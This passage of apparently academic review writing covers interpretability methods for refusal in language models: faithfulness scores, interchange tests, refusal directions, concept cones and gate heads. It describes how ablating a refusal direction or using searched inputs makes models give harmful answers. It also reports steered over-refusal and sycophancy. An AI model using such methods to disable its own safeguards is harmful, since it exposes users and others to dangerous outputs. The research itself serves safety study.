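A random vector is the usual control for a learned direction, but it may be too weak. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a misleading hint that had influenced the answer. In the strongest case, a direction fitted to the hint had a larger effect than a random direction with matching geometry. But fitting a direction the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect. A refusal study should likewise shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless", fit a direction by the same procedure, and count only the effect beyond what this direction produces.

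The two edits must also be of similar size. Giving both directions unit length does not ensure this, because projecting out a direction removes more when the activations have a larger component along it. Researchers should measure how much each intervention changed the activations.

Interchange needs a similar comparison, since inserting any foreign value may disturb the output. Suppose a value from a harmful prompt raises the refusal score by 5 points, and one from an unrelated harmless prompt raises it by 3. Only the 2-point difference is evidence of a response to harm. A study that patches a learned subspace should also report the effect of patching the whole state and the effect that remains when later neurons are kept within their natural range. An ablation study that finds little effect should repeat the test with a second kind of replacement and with likely backup components held at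 their normal values.

Eftekharizadeh treats a claim that fails a control as "not established" rather than false. A refusal direction that does no better than its scrambled counterpart might still matter at another layer or in combination with untested components.

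## What do faithfulness scores and interchange accuracy each show?

Researchers usually summarise their interventions on a circuit in one or two numbers. The most common is a *faithfulness score*, which measures how much of a behaviour the circuit produces when everything outside it carries the wrong input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often swapping activations between inputs has the result that a stated causal model predicts. A circuit can score well on one and badly on the other.

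### What a circuit recovers and what its removal costs

A faithfulness test compares a clean run, in which the behaviour occurs, with a corrupted run, in which it doesn't. For refusal, the clean run might use a harmful request and the corrupted run a matched harmless one. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, define two scores for a circuit $C$. Let $m$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-odds of refusing. Its value is $m_1$ in the clean run and $m_0$ in the corrupted run. It is $m_C$ when the circuit keeps its clean activity and everything else takes corrupted values, and $m_{-C}$ in the reverse case, which amounts to ablating the circuit. Then

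$$F(C) = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}, \qquad N(C) = \frac{m_1 - m_{-C}}{m_1 - m_0}.$$

$F$ is the share of the difference that the circuit recovers alone, and $N$ is the share that disappears without it.

Ablating a circuit is the same as keeping only the rest of the model, so $N(C)$ equals 1 minus the $F$ of everything outside $C$. $F(C)$ and $N(C)$ differ when the effects of the model's parts don't simply add up. If either of two paths can trigger a refusal, a circuit containing only one of them has an $F$ of 100 percent and an $N$ of 0. If refusal requires both paths, the same circuit has an $F$ of 0 and an $N$ of 100 percent.

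Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found a case close to the second kind while studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A circuit with 9,776 connections had an $N$ of 101.1 percent but an $F$ of only 16.9 percent. A circuit about ten times larger reached an $F$ of 76.8 percent.

They call a circuit faithful if $F$ is at least 85 percent. The threshold comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which looked for circuits that contained 1 to 2 percent of a small model's connections and recovered at least 85 percent of its performance. It was a working target and doesn't follow from the definition of $F$. The larger sycophancy circuit falls below it. But when only that circuit kept its clean activity, a judge model gave the answers an average sycophancy score of 75.1, compared with 80.5 for the unmodified model and 22.8 for the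 corrupted one. By that measure, the circuit recovers about 91 percent of the difference, which is above the threshold.

### A good average with three failures

Suppose that each of ten harmful prompts has refusal log-odds of +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, where a positive value means that the model refuses. The circuit alone gives +9 on seven prompts and −7 on the other three. The average is 4.2, so

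$$F = \frac{4.2 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 102.5\%.$$

The circuit appears to recover the whole effect and slightly more, yet on three of the ten prompts the model has changed from refusing to complying. Excessively strong refusals on the other seven conceal this. Other ways of scoring the same ten results give a different impression:

| Score | This circuit | Perfect circuit | Corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
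| $F$, from average log-odds | 102.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Recovery on each prompt, limited to 0–100%, then averaged | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Prompts the model still refuses | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Average distance from the clean log-odds | 6.8 | 0 | 8 |

By the last measure, the circuit is hardly closer to the full model than the corrupted run is.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a similar problem in the GPT-2 Small circuit for naming the person who receives an object, the most studied circuit in any language model. The circuit matched the full model on average but not on many individual prompts, and on a few prompts its faithfulness score reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

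### Different scores for the same circuit

Miller and colleagues also kept the circuit fixed and changed the test. The researchers who discovered the circuit had replaced the output of whole components outside it with average values, and reported that the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's preference for the correct name. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced values on individual connections, which fits the original description of the circuit, the median score rose well above 100 percent. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Using another prompt's values instead of averages also lowered it, though for individual connections this drop was not statistically significant.

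The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. The original score divided the circuit's average preference by the model's average preference. Dividing for each prompt first and then averaging gave much higher percentages. Suppose the model's preference is 1 on one prompt and 9 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 6. The first method gives 4.5/5, or 90 percent. The second averages 300 percent and 67 percent, which gives 183 percent. Prompts on which the model barely prefers the right answer dominate the second calculation and can produce enormous outliers.

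Some of these choices affect what the score measures as well as its value. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they could check which connections it used. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not when values are swapped in from another input, which leaves the information intact. Both answers are correct, because the circuit has to work out the positions in the first test and is given them in the second. Similarly, a refusal circuit found by zero ablation may include components that keep the model writing grammatical English, while one found by swapping harmful and harmless prompts may not.

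These 2024 experiments used small models, but the problem does not depend on model size, because $F$ is always relative to the choice of corrupted run and the method of inserting it.

### Adding a hypothesis

$F$ measures whether a computation is located in the circuit, and a researcher can calculate it without knowing what the circuit computes. A circuit with an $F$ of 100 percent on harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts may detect harm, combine harm with the absence of a licensing context, or respond to some difference in wording between the two sets.

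IIA requires the researcher to choose between such accounts before the test, though the test can distinguish a gate from a harm detector only if some of the swaps involve licensed requests. IIA also provides little evidence that components outside the proposed gate are irrelevant, because it leaves them all at their natural values, whereas a test of $F$ corrupts them all.

*Causal scrubbing*, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, combines the two ideas. The researcher states a hypothesis about what each part of the circuit computes, then replaces each part's activity with its activity on another prompt where, according to the hypothesis, it computes the same value. The researcher also replaces any activity that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activity from random prompts. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still show the behaviour.

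To test the gate model, an experimenter could run a harmless request with the gate set to the value it takes on a harmful but licensed request. The gate should be off for both, so the model should still answer. If the component detects only harm, the model will refuse the harmless request, and the hypothesis fails.

The full method treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method is often impractical, as Miller and colleagues note. A hypothesis can also pass by being too detailed. If every difference between prompts matters under the hypothesis, each value can be replaced only with itself, so the hypothesis passes automatically. Passing is therefore good evidence for a hypothesis only when many replacements are allowed under it.

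### Random circuits and shared benchmarks

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three common claims about circuits into statistical tests. The circuit should perform as well as the model, removing it should eliminate the model's ability, and it should contain no unnecessary connections. In the first test, the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. The ten-prompt circuit outperforms the model on seven of the ten. If that proportion held over enough prompts, the circuit would fail the test despite its $F$ of 102.5 percent.

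Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. The two from models compiled from known programs passed all three tests. Of the four from trained models, the circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed two tests, the circuit for completing code documentation passed one, and the two in GPT-2 Small passed none. About half of the connections in one of the GPT-2 circuits could be removed without making it less faithful. Both GPT-2 circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections.

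The results also cast doubt on $N$. For the same two circuits, corrupting the circuit alone had a larger effect than corrupting the entire model, which corresponds to an $N$ above 100 percent. This happened when the replacement values came from other prompts but not when they were zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. Their own tests are also limited, because a circuit passes the first two when the test finds no significant difference or dependence, and they did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass because there was too little data.

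Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark for comparing the methods that search for circuits. The whole model always has an $F$ of 100 percent, so a fair comparison must take size into account. If $f(k)$ is the score, as a fraction, of the circuit that a method finds when it may use a proportion $k$ of the connections, the benchmark calculates

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

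CPR measures how well circuits perform the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the model, so zero is best, and recovering too much counts as an error. But if a researcher averages the log-odds over prompts before calculating $f$, the ten-prompt circuit adds an error of only 0.025 at its size.

A second part of the benchmark uses interchange to score methods that locate causal variables. Distributed alignment search did best, and sparse-autoencoder features did no better than neurons. The hidden test set for the recipient task contains names absent from the public data, which guards against the memorisation that Sutter and colleagues found in a random network.

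Researchers can submit new methods to public leaderboards, and a 2025 workshop competition drew several. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining search methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved the circuit scores, while non-linear methods substantially improved the scores for causal variables. The second improvement is harder to interpret because a flexible enough map can find a causal model in a network that does not use it. The benchmark's tasks cover naming a recipient, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, but not refusal, so a method's rank is only indirect evidence that it would find the right refusal circuit.

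### Failures that interchange accuracy misses

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty scores on ten simulated systems, ranging from a gas to a microprocessor, whose correct high-level explanations are already established. Only the scores based on causal abstraction reliably distinguished the correct explanations from deliberately wrong ones. IIA was the weakest of these and detected two of six subtle faults, each introduced in a separate experiment. One reason is that IIA compares only outputs, so an explanation can get a perfect score even if it gives the wrong values for intermediate variables.

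Méloux and colleagues propose the *causal abstraction error*, a version of the measure of approximate abstraction described earlier. It measures how much the network and the simpler causal model differ on whichever variables the researcher wants to check, including internal ones, and averages the difference over many interventions. Unlike the earlier measure, it includes interventions that also disturb parts of the network the explanation leaves out. If those parts are irrelevant, as the explanation implies, disturbing them should not change any of the variables the explanation describes. The score detected all six faults, but missed two when these disturbances were left out.

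This result strongly supports testing the excluded parts, though the same team designed both the score and the experiments. The score would be difficult to apply to refusal. It relies on random disturbances, such as added noise, and in one experiment these pushed the system into states that made a correct explanation look worse. Any proposed explanation of refusal leaves out almost all of a language model, and enough noise in the excluded parts would disrupt any behaviour. The score also takes the alignment map as given, so it does not rule out a map flexible enough to create the match.

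The simulations also showed that the number of tests needed depends mainly on how rare the errors are rather than on the size of the network. If an explanation of refusal is wrong for 1 percent of pairs, a researcher must test 299 random pairs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Confidence in a score

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats every such score as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions. If each result lies between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the estimate is within

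$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average. The ten-prompt circuit's limited recovery score of 70 percent has a margin of 43 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 738 prompts. The bound doesn't apply to an unlimited score such as $F$, because a single extreme prompt could move the average by any amount.

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee's method gives intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. It also lets the researcher concentrate on suspected failures, then weights the results so that they still describe the original distribution. Its intervals adapt to the variation in the data, so they need fewer prompts. For a 13-head version of the recipient circuit, 102 prompts were enough to establish an average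 recovery of at least 90 percent, compared with 1,875 using a cruder interval. A circuit with only three of those heads scored almost as well (96.4 percent, against 97.2), so a well-established score does not necessarily identify a unique circuit.

The guarantee also does not cover other distributions. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a compressed version of it, swapping internal values at random. The two agreed on 99 percent of tests when each value had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but on 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Asiaee accepts that reliable estimation cannot show whether an explanation has the right causal structure.

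### What counts as refusing

All of these scores need a measure of refusal. The cheapest uses only the first token of the answer. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, use it to study models that accept spoken requests. If $z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$ after prompt $x$, their margin is

$$G(x) = \log \frac{\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \exp z_r(x)}{\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \exp z_a(x)},$$

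where $\mathcal{R}$ contains openings typical of refusals, such as "I'm" and "Sorry", and $\mathcal{A}$ contains openings typical of compliance, such as "Sure". The margin registers small effects that would not change the answer.

Foo and Lee ablated a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and measured the change in the margin. In separate runs, they had the models generate full answers and used a classifier to label each answer as harmful or not.

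| Model | Normal margin | Change after ablation | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The margin fell by broadly similar amounts in all four models, but the effect on their answers ranged from large to none. This is probably because Ultravox and DeSTA started with margins larger than the drop, so they may still have favoured a refusal. If the figures are comparable across runs, that cannot be the whole explanation, because subtracting the drop from the starting margin would leave Voxtral with a lower margin than Qwen2.5-Omni, yet fewer of Voxtral's refusals became harmful answers.

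In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin agreed with judgements of the full answer in 81 percent of 180 cases. Agreement rose to 97 percent when the margin was above 3 or below −3, and fell to 70 percent for answers after ablation, where the margin was usually near zero. The first token is thus least reliable when an intervention has brought the model close to changing its answer. (Different judges labelled the answers with and without ablation, which may account for some of the gap.)

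Another option is to store a refusal and a compliant answer and measure which one the model assigns a higher probability. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did this for sycophancy, comparing the average log-probability per token of two stored answers. This measure covers the whole answer, but the model receives the earlier words of each answer before it predicts the next one. After "I'm sorry, but I", it will probably predict "can't" even if it would never have begun that way. If an intervention lowers the log-probability of the first token of a 50-token answer by 10 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average falls by only 0.2.

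Judging complete answers comes closest to measuring the behaviour that matters, but it takes more computation and the judge makes mistakes. The result also depends on what the judge is asked. An evasive or useless reply is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, so the 0 percent for DeSTA does not mean that it kept refusing. To support a claim that a circuit explains why a model declines requests, a study needs a judge that looks for refusals in full answers, with the first-token margin as a more sensitive second measure. A study that reports only the margin has evidence only about how the answer begins.

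## Does a refusal direction explain refusal?

The best-known account of refusal is based on a vector, not on specific heads, neurons or circuits. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing one direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

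### One vector in each of 13 models

Chat software places template tokens after a user's request to mark where the request ends and the reply begins. At each layer $\ell$ and each of these template positions $i$, Arditi and colleagues averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful requests ($\mu$) and over 128 harmless ones ($\nu$), and took the difference:

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \mu_i^{(\ell)} - \nu_i^{(\ell)}.$$

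This gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position. They tested each candidate on another 32 requests of each kind and kept the one that was most effective at both causing and preventing refusal while otherwise affecting the model least.

They then tested the chosen vector on 100 new harmful requests and 100 new harmless ones. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones. Projecting the direction out at every layer and token made the models refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding the vector at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

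General damage to the model does not explain the loss of refusal. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 percent on MMLU without the direction and 79.9 percent with it. However, accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal. Their experiments are strong evidence that it controls refusal, but another of their results weakens the claim that it is necessary. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction raised Qwen 72B's rate of harmful answers from 8.5 to 78 percent. For Llama-2 70B, the rate reached 62.9 percent without the model's default system prompt (standing instructions that include safety guidelines), but only 4.4 percent with it. Some of the remaining replies may have been useless answers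 rather than refusals. Even so, something other than this direction seems able to prevent harmful answers in Llama-2, so the size of the effect depends on conditions such as the system prompt.

The same recipe works widely, across 13 models, but this is not yet a generalisation claim in the sense used here. The researchers fitted a new vector to each model and had no causal model whose predictions they could carry over to new cases. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, also points out that the original researchers first demonstrated the result in English.

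### What steering leaves open

The paper's title says that the direction mediates refusal, which is a claim about ordinary runs. Adding a vector shows only that doing so *can* make the model refuse, and removing one shows less about ordinary runs than it seems to.

Suppose a gate adds three coordinates of the residual stream, $s_1 + s_2 + d$, and the model refuses when the total is above 4. Every harmful request gives $s_1 = s_2 = 3$ and $d = 0$, and every harmless request gives zero for all three. Adding 5 to $d$ makes the model refuse a harmless request. But $d$ is zero in every ordinary run, so it doesn't contribute to ordinary refusals, and removing it has no effect. A researcher who tried both interventions would rightly reject $d$ as an explanation of refusal.

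But a direction halfway between $s_1$ and $d$ passes both tests. Adding 5 units of it to a harmless request raises the total to about 7. Projecting it out of a harmful request changes $(s_1, s_2, d)$ from $(3, 3, 0)$ to $(1.5, 3, -1.5)$, so the total falls from 6 to 3 and the model complies. Half of that fall comes from pushing $d$ to a value it never normally has. The same effect is at issue in the dispute over dormant pathways.

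The difference-in-means vector in this example is $(3, 3, 0)$. It has no dormant part, because a coordinate that never varies cannot contribute to a difference between averages. This is an advantage of Arditi and colleagues' method over searching for any vector that works. But their vector can still contain anything else that differed between the two sets of requests. The harmful requests came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so they probably also differed in style and vocabulary. Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of the direction remains unclear and that it could represent "harm" or "danger". They also describe their paper as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how to extract the direction.

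Some evidence comes from runs in which nobody changes the direction. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests produced a strong signal along the direction and harmless ones a weak one. Appending a text that stopped the model refusing also suppressed the signal, while random text of the same length did not. The signal therefore follows the model's behaviour even when the harmfulness of the request stays the same. This is consistent with the direction mediating refusal but doesn't establish it, because the appended text may also have affected refusal by other routes, and the analysis covers only one such text in one small model.

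### Cones of directions

If one direction were the only way to control refusal, a search for others should fail. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to look for vectors with the effects that Arditi and colleagues had described, and found many. Some formed a *concept cone*, the set of all combinations of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ with no negative weights:

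$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\},$$

leaving out the zero vector. With $n = 2$, this is a quarter of a plane. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Directions sampled from the cones could remove or induce refusal, though the weakest became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Among the Qwen models, larger ones supported cones with more dimensions.

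These results extend the control claim to whole families of directions. They also rule out the strongest reading of "single direction", that only one vector can control refusal. It is less clear whether they reveal several *mechanisms*.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that two perpendicular refusal directions can still affect each other. Removing either one left the other unchanged at that layer but weakened it in later layers, because those layers are nonlinear. They therefore defined a stricter condition, *representational independence*, which requires that removing either direction leave the cosine similarity between the other and the model's activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and still affected refusal far more than a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect, while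 combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not increase the effect. They concluded that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal.

The single gate described above would produce the same pattern. Take any direction at an angle $\theta$ between the $s_1$ and $s_2$ axes. Projecting it out of a harmful request leaves a total of

$$3 - 3\sin 2\theta,$$

which is never above 3, so the model always complies. Adding 5 units of it to a harmless request always gives a total of at least 5, so the model refuses. Every direction in this two-dimensional cone passes both tests. Removing $s_1$ leaves $s_2$ at 3, so the two are independent in the required sense, and removing both has a larger effect than removing either. Yet there is only one gate. The experiments show that refusal depends on several separable signals, but those signals may meet in a single component.

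Wollschläger and colleagues' training targets add to the doubt. They optimised all their directions to produce the same answers, which they had generated by intervening along the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that shared targets may prevent the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also tested whether a model's input can affect one of the independent directions, and found inputs that suppressed it and led the model to comply in 36 percent of cases. This shows that the direction is not permanently dormant, but it is weak evidence that it mediates refusal, because the search for those inputs also rewarded compliance directly.

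### Recognising harm and declining

A direction that controls refusal might work by making the model represent a request as harmful, or by making it more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared these possibilities in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The first evidence comes from the models' mistakes, in which they answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, so harmfulness and refusal did not coincide. At the last token of the request, the activations for these mistakes mostly resembled those for other requests of the same harmfulness. At the last template token, they resembled those for requests that got the same response. For instance, when Llama 2 wrongly refused harmless requests, its activations at the last token of the request still resembled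 those for other harmless requests. This evidence is observational, but it comes from ordinary runs.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. The harmfulness direction could make Llama 3 refuse up to 94 percent of harmless requests, and the refusal direction up to 100 percent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

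To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers asked the model after each request whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. If an intervention made the model treat a harmless request as harmful, the answer should switch from "No" to an affirmative word, whereas a tendency to refuse would favour "No". Adding the harmfulness direction caused this switch, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

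This experiment is better than another demonstration of steering because the two hypotheses predict different words. It supports two distinct claims about control, and it counts against the view that the refusal direction represents the model's judgement of harm. The direction may instead represent something as shallow as a tendency to begin the response with a negative word.

The findings also suggest a causal model in which the language model first represents a request's harmfulness and then, at the template tokens, determines whether to refuse. To show that the language model implements this causal model, researchers would have to transfer the harmfulness value from one ordinary request to another and check that both the refusal signal and the response changed as predicted. Harmfulness also cannot be the only input to the second step, because when Zhao and colleagues trained models to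 accept harmful requests, the responses changed but the models' internal measure of harmfulness hardly did.

### How an added vector changes the answer

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effects of steering through the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated the steered run as the clean run and the unsteered run on the same prompt as the corrupted one, and looked for the connections that carry the difference between them. They did this at every token of the answer where the two runs favoured different words, not only at the first token.

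About 8 to 11 percent of the connections from the steering layer onwards were enough for a faithfulness score of 85 percent. The rest recovered almost nothing. In the two smaller models, Cheng and colleagues also compared the difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors. The vectors pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42), but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90 percent or more. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10 percent of the effect.

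Cheng and colleagues tested whether steering relies more on where attention heads attend or on what they copy. They ran each model with and without the difference-in-means vector, and held one kind of activity at its unsteered value during the steered run. Freezing every attention score reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83 percent on average, with a range of 3 to 15 percent across models and prompts. Freezing the values that heads copy reduced it by 64 percent. Most of that reduction came from the vector's direct contribution to the values, since removing this contribution alone reduced the effect by 47 percent. Removing the vector's direct contribution to the feed-forward layers reduced the effect by 45 percent, so these layers matter too, although the researchers did not analyse them in detail.

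Cheng and colleagues have good evidence for a mediation claim about the effect of steering, but ordinary refusal may depend much more on attention scores. In Arditi and colleagues' analysis of Qwen 1.8B, the eight heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request, and they wrote much less to that direction when they attended elsewhere. Without steering, some component has to carry information from the request to the place where the reply begins. Adding the refusal vector at every token puts the signal there directly, so refusal depends less on where the heads attend.

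The overlap between circuits also helps explain the cones. Vectors that look unrelated can have the same effect because later components respond to something the vectors share. Cheng and colleagues set 85 to 96 percent of a vector's entries to zero, keeping those with the most influence on the output. Most of the steering effect survived, and the different vectors shared more of their important entries than chance would predict. But they added all the vectors at the same layer, and vectors added at other layers might affect the output through different components.

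### Models that reason before they answer

The chat models in these experiments begin their reply immediately. Many newer models first write a chain of thought, so there are many more points at which refusal could be determined. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four such models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. If refusal were determined before the chain of thought began, answers from the same chain would vary as much as answers from different chains.

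In all four models, compliance varied less within a chain of thought than across chains. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports the claim that the chain of thought mediates compliance in ordinary runs. The different chains for each prompt came from random sampling, so the prompt itself cannot explain why their outcomes differed. The model wrote every chain, and no vector was involved.

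The timing of the decision differed between models. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts on which the chain of thought strongly affected the outcome, and restarted the model from successively later sentences. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the first sentence often settled whether the model would refuse, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. That model was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, but it also differs from the Llama model in size and design, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

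Removing a refusal direction still increased harmful answers in all four models, so the control claim extends to them. But it worked less reliably than in the earlier chat models and typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent. Part of the original case was that refusal could be removed while other abilities stayed intact, which holds less well in these models.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) examined how steering and the chain of thought interact. They used the same Llama model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. In the steered conditions, they moved the activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the chain of thought.

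| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written during steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

(A direction taken from the end of the chain of thought, instead of the end of the request, gave 43 percent with the original chain.)

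The last row is an interchange intervention on a piece of text. Transferring the chain reproduced 48 of the 94 percentage points, about half the total effect. Steering with the original chain in place reproduced 39. The chain therefore mediates a large part of steering's effect, and keeping a chain written without steering partly blocks that effect. The division is approximate because the researchers report the most effective layer in each steered condition, and these layers may differ.

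The study covers one model, and Yang and colleagues did not test which sentences in the chain of thought matter. Their judge model agreed with human labels on 86 percent of 50 answers. Searching for stock phrases, a common way to count refusals, detected only 36 percent of them. For reasoning models, an explanation that mentions only a direction at the end of the prompt leaves out a cause, the chain of thought, that researchers can change separately.

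### The role of refusal training

None of this explains why refusal should lie so close to one direction in the first place. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that the repetitive wording of training examples is part of the reason. Developers train models on harmful requests paired with refusals, many of which begin with the same word. If the first token of the refusal is $r$, the gradient of the training loss at the last layer is

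$$g = -w_r + Wp,$$

where $W$ is the unembedding matrix, $w_r$ is its vector for that token, and $p$ contains the probabilities the model currently gives to each token. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so roughly towards $w_r$. When every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes in much the same direction.

Labunets measures how concentrated a set of vectors is by its *stable rank*, the total of their squared lengths divided by the part that lies along their strongest common direction. It equals 1 if all the vectors lie on one line, and 4 if they are spread equally over four perpendicular directions. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from the activation for each of 60 harmful requests. The differences had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. The model had no refusal direction that worked before instruction training,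 but it had one after the first stage of that training.

In the most informative experiment, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that began in 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different ways. Labunets then compared the first version of each copy that refused at least 60 percent of the time. Copies with more varied refusals had higher stable ranks, and removing a single direction reduced their refusals less.

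This supports the claim that changing the variety of refusals in training changes how well one direction controls the result. It also deepens the explanation in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, because it treats a background condition of the earlier experiments as a variable. The link to larger models is a conjecture, and Labunets did not test whether removing several directions would undo the protection. If the link holds, refusal in larger models has a dominant direction partly because of how developers happened to word their training examples.

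### A shared last stage

The single-direction account is most plausible as a claim about a late stage of refusal, where different reasons for declining converge. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. A decomposition into features suggested that the different kinds share a common core, while other features affect the style of the refusal.

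On this version of the account, the direction need not represent harm, and other vectors can work because they feed the same later components. This fits the separation of harmfulness from refusal, the overlapping circuits and the effect of repetitive training. It would also explain why one simple recipe worked in 13 models. However, the evidence for a shared response still comes largely from steering. When researchers in the 11-category study removed directions instead, several components of refusal remained.

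To test the account in ordinary runs, researchers need to swap the activation's value along the refusal direction between prompts. They could take two requests about lethal doses, one from a hospital pharmacist and one without any context, and replace the value in the pharmacist's request with the value from the other. If this value determines whether the model refuses, the model should now refuse the pharmacist, and the reverse swap should make it answer the other request. Ablation doesn't test this, because it sets the value to zero on every request. The swap should also have a larger effect than one along a direction fitted to shuffled labels. In a stricter version, researchers could disable the upstream components and restore only the value along the refusal direction. Passing these tests would support the claim that the direction mediates refusal. A claim about how the model implements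 refusal would still require a rule for how harm, context and the chain of thought set the value.

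## Is there a circuit that gates refusal?

A rule for refusal would have to specify which components turn a signal of harm into a decision to decline. Frank proposes a gate head near the middle of the model, followed by *amplifier* heads that strengthen the signal it starts. In Qwen3-8B, the proposed gate is in layer 17, just after the layers where Frank measures the signal for sensitive content. The main amplifiers are in layers 22 and 23.

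### Four tests for one head

Frank compares matched pairs of prompts, such as a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and, as a control, the same question about the Berlin Wall. The first test, *output attribution*, involves no intervention. For each prompt, it measures how strongly each head's output directly favours refusal words over the start of the model's answer to the control prompt. It then compares the results for the two prompts. The gate candidate ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads on 120 pairs.

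The second test changes one head's activity along a direction that separates sensitive prompts from their controls. Frank subtracts five times that activity, which reverses it instead of deleting it and may put the head in an unnatural state. The test then measures the probability the model assigns to its own answer to the control prompt when that answer follows the sensitive prompt. On the 24 pairs used for the search, a head in layer 22 had the largest effect, closing 8.8 percent of the gap between the two prompts. The gate candidate came sixth, with 1.8 percent.

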